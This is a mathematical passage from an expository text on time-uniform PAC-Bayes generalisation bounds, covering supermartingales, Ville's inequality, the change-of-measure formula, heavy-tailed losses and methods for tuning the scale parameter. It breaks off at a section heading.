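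Howard and colleagues make this trade-off precise for sub-Gaussian rewards. They show that, for any boundary obtained exactly by averaging over $\lambda$, some sub-Gaussian process crosses it with probability arbitrarily close to $\delta$, so lowering the boundary everywhere would raise the failure probability. They also computed a boundary that stays within a factor of two of the ordinary 95% interval over five orders of magnitude in sample size. An analyst who knows roughly how many pulls to expect can get closer still. *Nonparametric iterated-logarithm extensions of the sequential generalized likelihood ratio test* (2020) constructs confidence sequences that stay uniformly close to the fixed-sample Chernoff bound between a chosen smallest and largest sample size, and remain valid outside that range.

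## Covering every posterior the learner might choose

Each exponential supermartingale in the previous section concerns one hypothesis fixed in advance. A learner chooses among many hypotheses after seeing the data, and a bound that holds for each hypothesis separately can fail for the ones it chooses. For example, suppose a lottery sells 100 tickets at one euro each, and one ticket, picked at random, pays 100 euros. Every ticket is a fair bet, so Ville's inequality limits the chance that a given ticket is ever worth 20 euros to 1 in 20, and the true chance is 1 in 100. But a person who can choose a ticket after the draw can always take the one worth 100 euros.

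If a portfolio holds a hundredth of every lottery ticket, no ticket can be worth more than 100 times the portfolio. PAC-Bayes bounds use the same idea. The prior sets the share of each hypothesis's supermartingale in a portfolio, Ville's inequality bounds the portfolio's value, and the KL divergence turns this into a bound for any posterior.

### The change-of-measure formula

Let $\Theta$ be a finite set of hypotheses, $\nu$ a prior that gives each of them positive weight, and $h$ any real-valued function on $\Theta$. Then

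$$\log\sum_{\theta}\nu(\theta)e^{h(\theta)}=\max_{\rho}\Bigl\{\sum_\theta\rho(\theta)h(\theta)-\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\nu)\Bigr\},$$

where the maximum runs over all probability distributions on $\Theta$.

For the proof, let $Z=\sum_\theta\nu(\theta)e^{h(\theta)}$ and reweight the prior to get a new distribution, $\nu_h(\theta)=\nu(\theta)e^{h(\theta)}/Z$. For any $\rho$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\nu_h)=\sum_\theta\rho(\theta)\log\frac{\rho(\theta)\,Z}{\nu(\theta)e^{h(\theta)}}=\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\nu)-\sum_\theta\rho(\theta)h(\theta)+\log Z,$$

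and rearranging gives

$$\sum_\theta\rho(\theta)h(\theta)-\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\nu)=\log Z-\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\nu_h).$$

A KL divergence is never negative. Because $\log x\le x-1$, with equality only at $x=1$,

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\nu_h)=\sum_{\theta:\,\rho(\theta)>0}\rho(\theta)\log\frac{\nu_h(\theta)}{\rho(\theta)}\le\sum_{\theta:\,\rho(\theta)>0}\bigl(\nu_h(\theta)-\rho(\theta)\bigr)\le0,$$

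and equality holds only if $\rho=\nu_h$. The expression in braces is therefore at most $\log Z$, and $\rho=\nu_h$ attains this value. If $h$ is $-\gamma$ times the average loss, the maximiser $\nu_h$ is the Gibbs posterior from the first section.

Suppose two hypotheses have equal prior weight, with $h=2$ for the first and $h=0$ for the second. The left-hand side is $\log\frac{e^2+1}{2}\approx1.434$. On the right-hand side, using the prior as the posterior gives $1-0=1$, and putting all the weight on the first hypothesis gives $2-\log2\approx1.307$. The maximum occurs with weight 0.881 on the first hypothesis, which gives $1.762-0.328=1.434$.

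Most PAC-Bayes proofs use only the inequality that no posterior gives a value above $\log Z$. *Information on trajectories* (2026) points out that this discards exactly $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\nu_h)$, so a learner that adopts the Gibbs posterior $\nu_h$ loses nothing in this step.

Solomon Kullback stated the formula for finite sets in 1959. Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan, and independently Imre Csiszár, proved it for general sets in 1975. In the general version, integrals replace the sums, and the maximum becomes a supremum over posteriors with finite KL divergence from the prior. Seldin, Laviolette and colleagues (2011) stress in *PAC-Bayesian Inequalities for Martingales* that a single application of Markov's inequality to the prior average covers all posteriors, because the formula contains no probability statement about the data. Their bounds hold at one fixed sample size, but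 the same argument covers all rounds if Ville's inequality replaces Markov's.

### The master theorem

The following theorem is the core of the framework that Chugg and colleagues built. For each hypothesis $\theta$, let $U_t(\theta)$ be a process such that $e^{U_t(\theta)}$ is a supermartingale with $\mathbb E[e^{U_0(\theta)}]\le1$, and let $P_t(\theta)\le U_t(\theta)$ in every round. Fix the prior $\nu$ and the error probability $\delta$ before the data arrive. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all rounds $t$ and all posteriors $\rho$ at once,

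$$\mathbb E_{\theta\sim\rho}[P_t(\theta)]\le\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\nu)+\log\frac1\delta.$$

The proof first averages the supermartingales over the prior:

$$\bar L_t=\mathbb E_{\theta\sim\nu}\bigl[e^{U_t(\theta)}\bigr].$$

For finitely many hypotheses this is a weighted sum with fixed weights, so

$$\mathbb E[\bar L_t\mid\mathcal F_{t-1}]=\sum_\theta\nu(\theta)\,\mathbb E\bigl[e^{U_t(\theta)}\mid\mathcal F_{t-1}\bigr]\le\sum_\theta\nu(\theta)\,e^{U_{t-1}(\theta)}=\bar L_{t-1}.$$

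Hence $\bar L_t$ is a nonnegative supermartingale. For infinitely many hypotheses, Tonelli's theorem allows the same exchange of expectations because the integrand is nonnegative. The same exchange in round 0 gives $\mathbb E[\bar L_0]\le1$. Both steps need a prior that does not depend on the data, a condition that a later section relaxes.

Next, the change-of-measure formula with $h=U_t$ rewrites the average. It applies to each possible data sequence separately:

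$$\bar L_t=\exp\,\sup_\rho\bigl\{\mathbb E_{\theta\sim\rho}[U_t(\theta)]-\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\nu)\bigr\}.$$

By Ville's inequality, with probability at least $1-\delta$, $\bar L_t$ stays below $1/\delta$ in all rounds. Taking logarithms shows that the supremum stays below $\log(1/\delta)$, and so does the expression in braces for every posterior. Since $P_t(\theta)\le U_t(\theta)$, the theorem follows.

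### The supremum and free updating

If the posterior were fixed in advance, it would be enough to know that

$$\sup_\rho\,\mathbb E\Bigl[\exp\bigl(\mathbb E_{\theta\sim\rho}[U_t(\theta)]-\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\nu)\bigr)\Bigr]\le1.$$

Here the posterior comes first and the data second. A learner proceeds in the opposite order, so the proof needs the stronger statement

$$\mathbb E\Bigl[\sup_\rho\exp\bigl(\mathbb E_{\theta\sim\rho}[U_t(\theta)]-\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\nu)\bigr)\Bigr]\le1.$$

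In the lottery, any ticket fixed in advance has an expected value of 1, while the best ticket has an expected value of 100. The KL divergence between a point mass on one ticket and the uniform prior is $\log100$, and subtracting it in the exponent brings 100 back down to 1. A smaller penalty would leave more than one euro, which is exactly what the portfolio is worth in every outcome.

Because the theorem covers all rounds and all posteriors at once, a learner can change its posterior after every round. With high probability, the bound holds simultaneously for $\rho_1$ in round 1, $\rho_2$ in round 2, and so on, whatever rule produced them. The learner may follow Bayes' rule, run a few steps of an optimiser, or start again from scratch. It may also use $\rho_t$ to choose the next action, provided each hypothesis's process remains a supermartingale under that choice.

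Repeated updates add no penalty to the bound because it depends only on the divergence between the prior and the current posterior. If a learner with 16 hypotheses and a uniform prior moved all its weight to a different hypothesis each round, its KL term would be $\log16\approx2.77$ whether it had run for ten rounds or a million. Chugg and colleagues illustrate this with Gaussian process classification, a Bayesian method that places a prior on functions and predicts labels from their signs. The posterior changes with each observation, and a single bound covers the whole sequence of posteriors.

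For a particular sequence of posteriors, the process $\exp(\mathbb E_{\rho_t}[U_t(\theta)]-\mathrm{KL}(\rho_t\,\|\,\nu))$ need not be a supermartingale. It can jump upwards when the learner switches from a hypothesis with a small $U_t$ to one with a large $U_t$. But it never exceeds the supermartingale $\bar L_t$, so the bound that Ville's inequality gives for $\bar L_t$ also holds for this process. Statisticians call a nonnegative process that lies below such a supermartingale an e-process.

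### Hypotheses that share their data

The learner evaluates all its hypotheses on the same observations, so their martingales are dependent. Seldin and colleagues call them "simultaneously evolving and interdependent martingales". This dependence does not invalidate the proof, because the proof combines the martingales only by averaging, and the expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations even when the terms are dependent. *PAC-Bayes-Bernstein Inequality for Martingales and its Application to Multiarmed Bandits* (2011) likewise requires only a condition on each hypothesis's conditional mean.

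In an extreme case, one martingale is the negative of another. Take the coin gambler's total $M_t$ and its mirror image $-M_t$ as two "hypotheses" with prior weight 1/2 each. The average of their exponential supermartingales is

$$\tfrac12\bigl(e^{\lambda M_t}+e^{-\lambda M_t}\bigr)e^{-\lambda^2t/2},$$

and a point mass on either one has KL divergence $\log2$. The theorem then yields $\lambda|M_t|-\lambda^2t/2\le\log(2/\delta)$, the same two-sided bound that one obtains by spending $\delta/2$ on each direction.

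The arms of a bandit are another case. With rewards between 0 and 1, the previous section's supermartingales give, for all rounds and all distributions $\rho$ over the $K$ arms,

$$\sum_{a=1}^K\rho(a)\Bigl(\lambda M_t(a)-\frac{\lambda^2}{8}N_a(t)\Bigr)\le\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\nu)+\log\frac1\delta.$$

Here $M_t(a)$ is the sum of centred rewards from arm $a$, and $N_a(t)$ is the number of times it has been pulled. These martingales are strongly dependent, since only one can change in any round, and which one depends on past rewards. With a uniform prior and a posterior that is a point mass on arm $a$, the right-hand side is $\log(K/\delta)$, the same as a union bound over arms would give. The theorem improves on the union bound when the posterior spreads its weight over several arms, and it also applies when there are infinitely many hypotheses.

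The processes must all be supermartingales with respect to the same history. Suppose hypothesis 1 is tested on a fair coin's tosses and hypothesis 2 on the same tosses one round late. Each process is a martingale given its own past, but someone who sees both knows hypothesis 2's next step in advance, so the averaging step fails. This would not matter at a single fixed sample size, because Markov's inequality requires only the unconditional expectation.

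### Losses between 0 and 1

Let $f_t(Z_t,\theta)\in[0,1]$ be the loss of hypothesis $\theta$ on the observation $Z_t$. The loss function may change from round to round if the history determines it beforehand. Write $\mu_t(\theta)=\mathbb E[f_t(Z_t,\theta)\mid\mathcal F_{t-1}]$ for the conditional expected loss and $\Delta_t(\theta)=\mu_t(\theta)-f_t(Z_t,\theta)$ for the difference. By Hoeffding's lemma, $\Delta_t(\theta)$ is conditionally sub-Gaussian with parameter 1/2, so for fixed $\lambda>0$

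$$\exp\Bigl(\lambda\sum_{i=1}^t\Delta_i(\theta)-\frac{\lambda^2}{8}t\Bigr)$$

is a supermartingale. Inserting its logarithm into the master theorem and dividing by $\lambda t$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $t\ge1$ and all $\rho$,

$$\frac1t\sum_{i=1}^t\mathbb E_{\theta\sim\rho}[\mu_i(\theta)]\le\frac1t\sum_{i=1}^t\mathbb E_{\theta\sim\rho}[f_i(Z_i,\theta)]+\frac\lambda8+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\nu)+\log(1/\delta)}{\lambda t}.$$

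At $t=n$, replacing $\lambda$ by $\lambda/n$ recovers Catoni's bound from the first section exactly, so extending the bound to all other rounds and to dependent data does not loosen it at round $n$. In the earlier example, with $\delta=0.05$ and a posterior concentrated on one of two equally weighted hypotheses, the last two terms summed to 0.043 at $n=1000$. With the same scale parameter, now written $\lambda=0.172$, they sum to 0.236 after 100 rounds and 0.024 after 10,000. Tuning $\lambda$ for each of those rounds would instead give 0.136 and 0.014. The next section discusses how to choose $\lambda$.

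### What the bound measures when the data drift

If the observations are independent draws from one distribution and the loss function stays fixed, $\mu_i(\theta)$ is the same in every round, and the left-hand side is the ordinary expected loss. With adaptive data, the left-hand side is the average of the conditional expected losses in the rounds that took place. This average depends on the learner's past actions and can differ greatly from the expected loss in the next round.

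Suppose a hypothesis predicts rewards with an expected loss of 0.1 on arm 1 and 0.5 on arm 2. The learner pulls arm 1 for 900 rounds, then arm 2 for 100. The bound correctly limits the average conditional loss, which is 0.14, but the expected loss will be 0.5 per round if the learner continues with arm 2. Chugg and colleagues warn that, although their theorem places no explicit conditions on the data, the result may be meaningless if the data or losses are badly behaved. To draw conclusions about future rounds, an analyst must add an assumption, such as a constant mean reward for each arm.

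The bound also applies the current posterior $\rho_t$ to all past rounds, including those in which the learner used a different one. It limits $\sum_{i\le t}\mathbb E_{\rho_t}[\Delta_i(\theta)]$, whereas the learner's loss in round $i$ depends on $\rho_{i-1}$. A regret proof therefore needs further steps to connect this bound on hypotheses to the loss from the actions taken.

### When the KL divergence is large or infinite

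For a uniform prior on the interval $[0,1]$ and a posterior uniform on a subinterval of width $w$, the KL divergence is $\log(1/w)$, which is about 4.6 for $w=0.01$ and 13.8 for $w=10^{-6}$. For $d$ parameters, each narrowed in this way, the divergence is $d$ times as large. It grows without limit as the posterior shrinks to a point, and it is infinite for a point mass, where the theorem still holds but gives no information.

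A finite KL divergence can also be too large. With the best $\lambda$, the penalty for losses between 0 and 1 is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\nu)+\log(1/\delta)}{2t}},$$

which exceeds 1, and hence any possible loss, once the numerator exceeds $2t$. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) builds such a limit into its theorem for sub-Gaussian losses, which falls back on the worst possible risk when the KL divergence exceeds the sample size. The prior can make all the difference. *Information on trajectories* compares two priors for a large neural network, keeping the data, the classifier and the martingale fixed. An uninformed prior gave a vacuous bound, and a prior centred on the pretrained weights gave a tight one.

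Some other distances between distributions remain finite for point masses. Chugg and colleagues prove a version of their theorem for integral probability metrics, which measure the largest difference $\mathbb E_\rho[g]-\mathbb E_\nu[g]$ over a chosen family of functions $g$. If this family contains $U_t$, the metric can replace the KL divergence in the bound. The Wasserstein distance, for example, uses functions that change by at most one unit per unit of distance between hypotheses. *PAC-Bayes Learning From an Optimisation Perspective* (Haddouche, 2024) uses it to train predictors with a single parameter setting, which the KL approach cannot do. This requires an assumption on how quickly the losses vary with $\theta$. If each loss changes by at most $\ell$ per unit of distance, then $\Delta_i$ changes by at most $2\ell$, and the worst-case penalty per round is $2\ell$ times the Wasserstein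 distance. Unlike the KL penalty, this penalty does not shrink as $t$ grows.

### Convex functions and reverse time

For losses close to 0 or 1, bounds on the binary KL divergence are much tighter than bounds on the difference between expected and observed loss. For two probabilities $p$ and $q$ it is

$$\mathrm{kl}(p\,\|\,q)=p\log\frac pq+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

Let $\hat R_t(\theta)$ be the average loss over the first $t$ rounds and $R(\theta)$ the expected loss, assumed constant across rounds. The goal is to bound $\mathrm{kl}(\hat R_t(\theta)\,\|\,R(\theta))$, or some other convex function of the two. The one-step check used so far relies on the exponential of a sum splitting into one factor per round. It cannot be applied here because a convex function of an average does not split this way.

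Chugg and colleagues instead run time backwards. Suppose we know which losses occurred in the first four rounds, say 1, 1, 0 and 1, but not in which order. If every order is equally likely, the loss in round 4 was a 1 with probability 3/4, in which case the first three average 2/3; otherwise they average 1. The expected average after three rounds is $\frac34\cdot\frac23+\frac14\cdot1=\frac34$, equal to the average after four. The running average is therefore a martingale in reverse time, although it is not one in forward time. By Jensen's inequality, a convex function of it can only increase in expectation as time runs backwards. Such a process $M_t$ is a reverse submartingale. If it is nonnegative, a counterpart of Ville's inequality applies:

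$$\mathbb P(\text{there is a }t\ge n\text{ with }M_t\ge u)\le\frac{\mathbb E[M_n]}{u}.$$

This yields a bound that holds for all rounds from $n$ onwards. It is as tight at round $n$ as the fixed-time version but does not improve later. To cover all rounds with a shrinking bound, Chugg and colleagues use stitching, which divides the rounds into epochs of doubling length. Within each epoch the bound uses the sample size at which the epoch began, so at round 1023 it still uses 512. The stitched bound also contains an extra term of order $\log\log t$.

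The argument requires exchangeable data, meaning that every reordering of the observations has the same probability. Bandit data are generally not exchangeable. If a learner starts with arm 1 and switches to arm 2 after the first reward of 0, arm 1 can come before arm 2 but never after it. The loss function must also stay the same over time, because otherwise swapping two observations would change their losses.

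Two other methods give binary KL bounds without exchangeability, as long as each hypothesis's expected loss given the history is constant. Seldin and colleagues prove that at a fixed sample size $n$, for all posteriors,

$$\mathrm{kl}\bigl(\mathbb E_\rho[\hat R_n(\theta)]\,\big\|\,\mathbb E_\rho[R(\theta)]\bigr)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\nu)+\log\frac{n+1}{\delta}}{n}.$$

The proof shows that replacing the dependent losses with independent 0-or-1 variables that have the same means can only increase the expectation of a convex function. A union bound over $n$ then covers all rounds.

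The second method uses betting. For each hypothesis, an imaginary gambler multiplies their wealth in round $i$ by $1+\lambda_i(\theta)(f(Z_i,\theta)-R(\theta))$, where the stake $\lambda_i(\theta)$ is predictable and small enough to keep the factor nonnegative. The factor has conditional mean 1, so the wealth is a martingale in forward time. Francesco Orabona and Kwang-Sung Jun found a strategy whose wealth is within a factor of about $\pi\sqrt t$ of the wealth from the best constant stake in hindsight. The logarithm of the latter is at least $t\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R_t(\theta)\,\|\,R(\theta))$, so the master theorem gives a binary KL bound whose only additional term is about $\log(\pi\sqrt t)/t$. Jang and colleagues published the betting result in 2023. Chugg and colleagues present it for independent data, but the argument uses only the constant conditional mean.

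The table compares upper bounds on the expected loss after 1,000 rounds for an observed loss of zero, $\delta=0.05$ and a posterior concentrated on one of two equally weighted hypotheses.

| Method | Rounds covered | Data | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of losses, $\lambda=0.172$ | all | adaptive | 0.043 |
| Binary KL, Seldin and colleagues | one | constant conditional mean | 0.011 |
| The same with a union bound | all | constant conditional mean | 0.024 |
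| Binary KL in reverse time | all | independent | 0.025 |
| Binary KL by betting | all | constant conditional mean | 0.008 |

The betting method performs best here, even though it covers every round and allows dependent data. The reverse-time method is more general in another respect, since it handles any convex function as well as bounds for the sample variance. If the conditional mean drifts, only the bound in the first row of the table applies unchanged, and it then limits the average conditional loss.

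### Heavy-tailed losses

The master theorem does not require bounded losses, only a suitable supermartingale. Haddouche and Guedj (2023), in *PAC-Bayes Generalisation Bounds for Heavy-Tailed Losses Through Supermartingales*, developed time-uniform bounds concurrently with Chugg and colleagues. They combined Ville's inequality with a supermartingale that Bernard Bercu and Abderrahmen Touati had found in 2008. It exists whenever the losses have finite conditional second moments:

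$$\exp\Bigl(\lambda\sum_{i=1}^t\Delta_i(\theta)-\frac{\lambda^2}{6}\sum_{i=1}^t\bigl(\Delta_i(\theta)^2+2\,\mathbb E[\Delta_i(\theta)^2\mid\mathcal F_{i-1}]\bigr)\Bigr).$$

The one-step check uses the inequality $e^{x-x^2/6}\le1+x+x^2/3$, which holds for every real $x$. Setting $x=\lambda\Delta_i(\theta)$ and taking conditional expectations removes the linear term, because $\Delta_i(\theta)$ has mean zero given the history. The remaining bound is $1+\frac{\lambda^2}{3}\mathbb E[\Delta_i(\theta)^2\mid\mathcal F_{i-1}]$, which is at most the exponential of its second term. Subtracting the observed square in the exponent controls the effect of rare large losses, which might otherwise give $e^{\lambda\Delta_i(\theta)}$ an infinite expectation.

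In the resulting bound, the term $\lambda/8$ for bounded losses becomes

$$\frac{\lambda}{6t}\sum_{i=1}^t\mathbb E_{\theta\sim\rho}\bigl[\Delta_i(\theta)^2+2\,\mathbb E[\Delta_i(\theta)^2\mid\mathcal F_{i-1}]\bigr].$$

For independent losses with variance $\sigma^2$, this tends to $\lambda\sigma^2/2$, the same value as for normal noise with that variance. Over a short run, an outlier can loosen the bound; for example, a single deviation of size 100 in 1,000 rounds adds about $1.7\lambda$. To compute the bound, the analyst also needs an upper limit on the conditional second moments, which cannot be read directly from the data.

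For nonnegative losses, Chugg and colleagues give a simpler version in which this term is $\lambda/2$ times the average conditional mean of the squared loss. This works because a nonnegative loss can fall below its mean by at most the mean itself. Its distribution can therefore have a heavy tail only above the mean, which does not invalidate an upper bound on the expected loss.

Chugg and colleagues leave open whether a time-uniform PAC-Bayes bound exists when only a $p$-th moment with $1<p<2$ is finite. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) constructs supermartingales for this setting, but they do not yield the risk in closed form. For nonnegative losses and upper bounds on the risk, a short argument suffices. For every $x\ge0$ we have $e^{-x}\le1-x+x^p$, because $e^{-x}-1+x$ is at most both $x^2/2$ and $x$. With $x=\lambda f_i(Z_i,\theta)$ this gives

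$$\mathbb E\bigl[e^{\lambda\Delta_i(\theta)}\mid\mathcal F_{i-1}\bigr]\le\exp\bigl(\lambda^p\,\mathbb E[f_i(Z_i,\theta)^p\mid\mathcal F_{i-1}]\bigr).$$

If the conditional $p$-th moments are at most $v$, the master theorem then bounds the average conditional risk by the average observed loss plus

$$\lambda^{p-1}v+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\nu)+\log(1/\delta)}{\lambda t}.$$

Tuning $\lambda$ for round $t$ makes this shrink like $t^{-(p-1)/p}$. Aminian's *Generalization Bounds for Heavy-Tailed Losses* obtains the same rate in the sample size. For $p=3/2$ the rate is $t^{-1/3}$, so ten times the precision takes a thousand times the data, compared with a hundred times when the variance is finite.

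Losses that can be very large in both directions need a different treatment, because $e^{\lambda\Delta_i(\theta)}$ may have an infinite expectation for every $\lambda>0$. One remedy is truncating extreme values, which Rodríguez-Gálvez, Rivasplata and colleagues use in *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments* (2024) to get rates that range from $1/\sqrt n$ when only the second moment is finite to $1/n$ as the losses become essentially bounded. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) describes a smoother variant by Matthew Holland, which replaces a rescaled loss $u$ by $u-u^3/6$ for $|u|\le\sqrt2$ and by a constant for larger $|u|$. His bound resembles the one for bounded losses but has an extra term that slows convergence when the losses are not sub-Gaussian.

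## Tuning the bound without knowing the variance or the stopping time

Every bound in the previous section contains a scale parameter $\lambda$ that the analyst fixes before the data arrive. The best value depends on how much the observations vary, how far the posterior moves from the prior, and when the learner stops, none of which the analyst knows in advance.

### What the best scale parameter depends on

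For each hypothesis $\theta$, let $M_t(\theta)=\xi_1(\theta)+\dots+\xi_t(\theta)$ be a martingale whose increments are at most $K$ in size, and let

$$V_t(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^t\mathbb E[\xi_i(\theta)^2\mid\mathcal F_{i-1}]$$

be its variance sum. For $x\le1$ we have $e^x\le1+x+(e-2)x^2$. Setting $x=\lambda\xi_i(\theta)$ with $0<\lambda\le1/K$ and taking conditional expectations removes the linear term, so $\exp(\lambda M_t(\theta)-(e-2)\lambda^2V_t(\theta))$ is a supermartingale. By the master theorem, with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all rounds and all posteriors,

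$$\mathbb E_\rho[M_t]\le\frac{A}{\lambda}+(e-2)\lambda\,\mathbb E_\rho[V_t],\qquad A=\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\nu)+\log\frac1\delta.$$

Seldin and colleagues proved a two-sided version for one fixed sample size. The right-hand side is smallest at

$$\lambda^*=\sqrt{\frac{A}{(e-2)\,\mathbb E_\rho[V_t]}},$$

where it equals $2\sqrt{(e-2)\,\mathbb E_\rho[V_t]\,A}$.

With $\delta=0.05$, a KL divergence of 3 and 10,000 rounds, a loss that is 0 or 1 with equal probability has a variance sum of 2,500, and $\lambda^*$ is about 0.058. If the loss is 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, the variance sum is 99 and $\lambda^*$ is about 0.29. Stopping after 100 rounds instead of 10,000 multiplies $\lambda^*$ by ten. $\lambda^*$ is also 3.3 times as large for a posterior with a KL divergence of 30 as for a posterior that equals the prior.

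Small errors in $\lambda$ loosen the bound only slightly. Using $c\lambda^*$ instead of $\lambda^*$ multiplies the bound by $(c+1/c)/2$, so an error by a factor of two increases it by 25%, and an error by a factor of ten makes it about five times as large.

We cannot compute $\lambda^*$ from the data and insert it into the bound, because the theorem covers one value of $\lambda$ per application and different outcomes call for different values. With a single hypothesis and normal rewards, such tuning would imply that the sum of centred rewards stays below $\sigma\sqrt{2t\log(1/\delta)}$ in all rounds, which contradicts the law of the iterated logarithm. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* identifies this mistake in two published extensions of PAC-Bayes bounds to sub-Gaussian losses, one by Guedj and Pujol and one by Hellström and Durisi, who later corrected theirs.

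The valid remedies all spread the error probability over many values of $\lambda$, but they differ in how they divide it. Each remedy increases the bound's confidence term by roughly the negative logarithm of the share it gives to values near $\lambda^*$.

### A grid of values

Seldin and colleagues divide $\delta$ equally among the values of a geometric grid, which starts at $1/K$ and shrinks by a factor $c>1$ at each step. The grid can be finite because the variance sum is at most $K^2n$ after $n$ rounds, so $\lambda^*$ cannot fall below a known limit. The number of values needed is

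$$N=\left\lceil\frac{1}{\ln c}\,\ln\sqrt{\frac{(e-2)\,n}{\ln(2/\delta)}}\,\right\rceil+1,$$

and the resulting bound for a fixed $n$ and all posteriors is

$$|\mathbb E_\rho[M_n]|\le(1+c)\sqrt{(e-2)\,\mathbb E_\rho[V_n]\Bigl(\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\nu)+\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}\Bigr)}.$$

If the variance is so small that $\lambda^*$ exceeds $1/K$, the bound is instead $2K(\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\nu)+\ln(2N/\delta))$. A finer grid lowers the factor $1+c$ but raises $N$. With $c=1.1$, $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the grid has 41 values and adds $\ln41\approx3.7$ to the KL divergence. For a million rounds, it has 65 values and adds 4.2. With a variance sum of 2,500 and a KL divergence of 3, the bound on the average error after 10,000 rounds is 0.029, compared with 0.022 if the analyst had known $\lambda^*$.

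A companion theorem uses only the ranges of the increments, so its grid needs to adapt only to the KL divergence. The price it states is

$$\frac{\ln2}{2\ln c}\left(1+\ln\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\nu)}{\ln(2/\delta)}\right),$$

which tends to minus infinity as the posterior approaches the prior. The printed formula therefore cannot be right for posteriors close to the prior.

Both theorems hold at a single sample size, which must be known in advance to build the variance grid. *PAC-Bayes-Bernstein Inequality for Martingales and its Application to Multiarmed Bandits* covers all rounds with a union bound, which adds $2\ln(t+1)$ to the KL divergence. It allows a different $\lambda_t$ for each round, but the analyst must still set the whole sequence beforehand by guessing the variance and the KL divergence. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* shows that a union bound can extend any fixed-time PAC-Bayes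 bound to all rounds. As an alternative to grids, it divides the possible outcomes into events and selects a parameter for each event, which works even when $\lambda^*$ has no explicit formula.

A less wasteful method combines an infinite grid with Ville's inequality. Each value $\lambda_j=2^{-j}$, for $j=0,1,2,\dots$, gets a share $\delta/((j+1)(j+2))$ of the failure probability, and the shares sum to $\delta$. Ville's inequality bounds each supermartingale over all rounds at once, so no union bound over rounds is needed. After seeing the data, the learner may pick the $j$ that gives the smallest bound, which adds $\log((j+1)(j+2))$ to the $\log(1/\delta)$ term. The best $j$ grows like the logarithm of the variance sum, so the added term grows like the iterated logarithm of that sum.

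The union bound can still be tightened. If each supermartingale $L_t^{(j)}$ receives a weight $w_j$, the weighted sum is at least as large as any single term $w_jL_t^{(j)}$, so applying Ville's inequality to the sum gives a bound at least as tight. Replacing the sum with an integral over $\lambda$ gives the method of mixtures.

### Averaging over a normal distribution

Suppose now that the increments are conditionally sub-Gaussian with predictable parameters $\sigma_i$, and write $H_t=\sigma_1^2+\dots+\sigma_t^2$. Then $\exp(\lambda M_t-\lambda^2H_t/2)$ is a supermartingale for every real $\lambda$. We average it over $\lambda$ with a normal distribution of mean zero and variance $\gamma^2$:

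$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\frac{1}{\gamma\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\Bigl(\lambda M_t-\frac{\lambda^2}{2}\Bigl(H_t+\frac1{\gamma^2}\Bigr)\Bigr)\,d\lambda.$$

With $a=H_t+1/\gamma^2$, the exponent equals

$$-\frac a2\Bigl(\lambda-\frac{M_t}{a}\Bigr)^2+\frac{M_t^2}{2a}.$$

The part that depends on $\lambda$ integrates to $\sqrt{2\pi/a}$, which leaves

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\gamma^2H_t}}\exp\left(\frac{\gamma^2M_t^2}{2(1+\gamma^2H_t)}\right).$$

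This is again a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1, so its logarithm can go into the master theorem. Since $\mathbb E_\rho[M_t^2]\ge(\mathbb E_\rho[M_t])^2$, we get, with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all rounds and posteriors,

$$|\mathbb E_\rho[M_t]|\le\sqrt{2\Bigl(H_t+\frac1{\gamma^2}\Bigr)\Bigl(\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\nu)+\log\frac1\delta+\frac12\log(1+\gamma^2H_t)\Bigr)}.$$

The bound needs no further correction to be two-sided, because the normal distribution covers both positive and negative $\lambda$. If the sub-Gaussian parameters differ between hypotheses, the same formula holds with $\mathbb E_\rho[H_t]$ in place of $H_t$, because $x^2/y$ is jointly convex and the logarithm is concave.

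Chugg and colleagues derive this kind of bound, but their December 2023 version loses a factor of 2. Their calculation reaches the correct exponent and then drops the 2 from its denominator in the last line. Their corollary consequently has $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\nu)+\log(1/\delta)$ where twice that sum should stand:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\gamma^2H_t}{\gamma^2}\Bigl(\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\nu)+\log\frac{1+\gamma^2H_t}{\delta}\Bigr)}.$$

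For $t=10{,}000$, $H_t=2{,}500$, a KL divergence of 3, $\delta=0.05$ and $\gamma^2=0.01$, the printed boundary gives an average error of 0.0155, less than the 0.0173 from an ideally tuned bound for that round alone. No mixture can do better than ideal tuning, since an average over $\lambda$ never exceeds the maximum over $\lambda$. The printed boundary also fails at its stated level. For a single hypothesis, it equals the correct two-sided boundary for an error probability of $\sqrt\delta$, so when $M_t$ is Brownian motion and $\delta=0.05$, $M_t$ crosses it upwards with probability at least 11%.

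The correction changes Chugg and colleagues' comparison with McAllester's 1999 bound. For losses between 0 and 1 and a fixed sample size $n$, McAllester's penalty is $\sqrt{(\mathrm{KL}+\log(n/\delta))/(2(n-1))}$. Chugg and colleagues report that a suitable $\gamma^2$ improves on this by a factor of $\sqrt2$. With the missing 2 restored, the same $\gamma^2$ gives McAllester's formula with $\sqrt n$ in place of $n$ inside the logarithm. The resulting bound is still slightly tighter than McAllester's, and it holds in all rounds.

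The analyst must choose $\gamma^2$ in advance, but this choice matters far less than the choice of a single $\lambda$. In the example, the best $\gamma^2$ is about 0.006, but any value between 0.001 and 1 gives an average error between 0.020 and 0.022.

### Balsubramani's theorem

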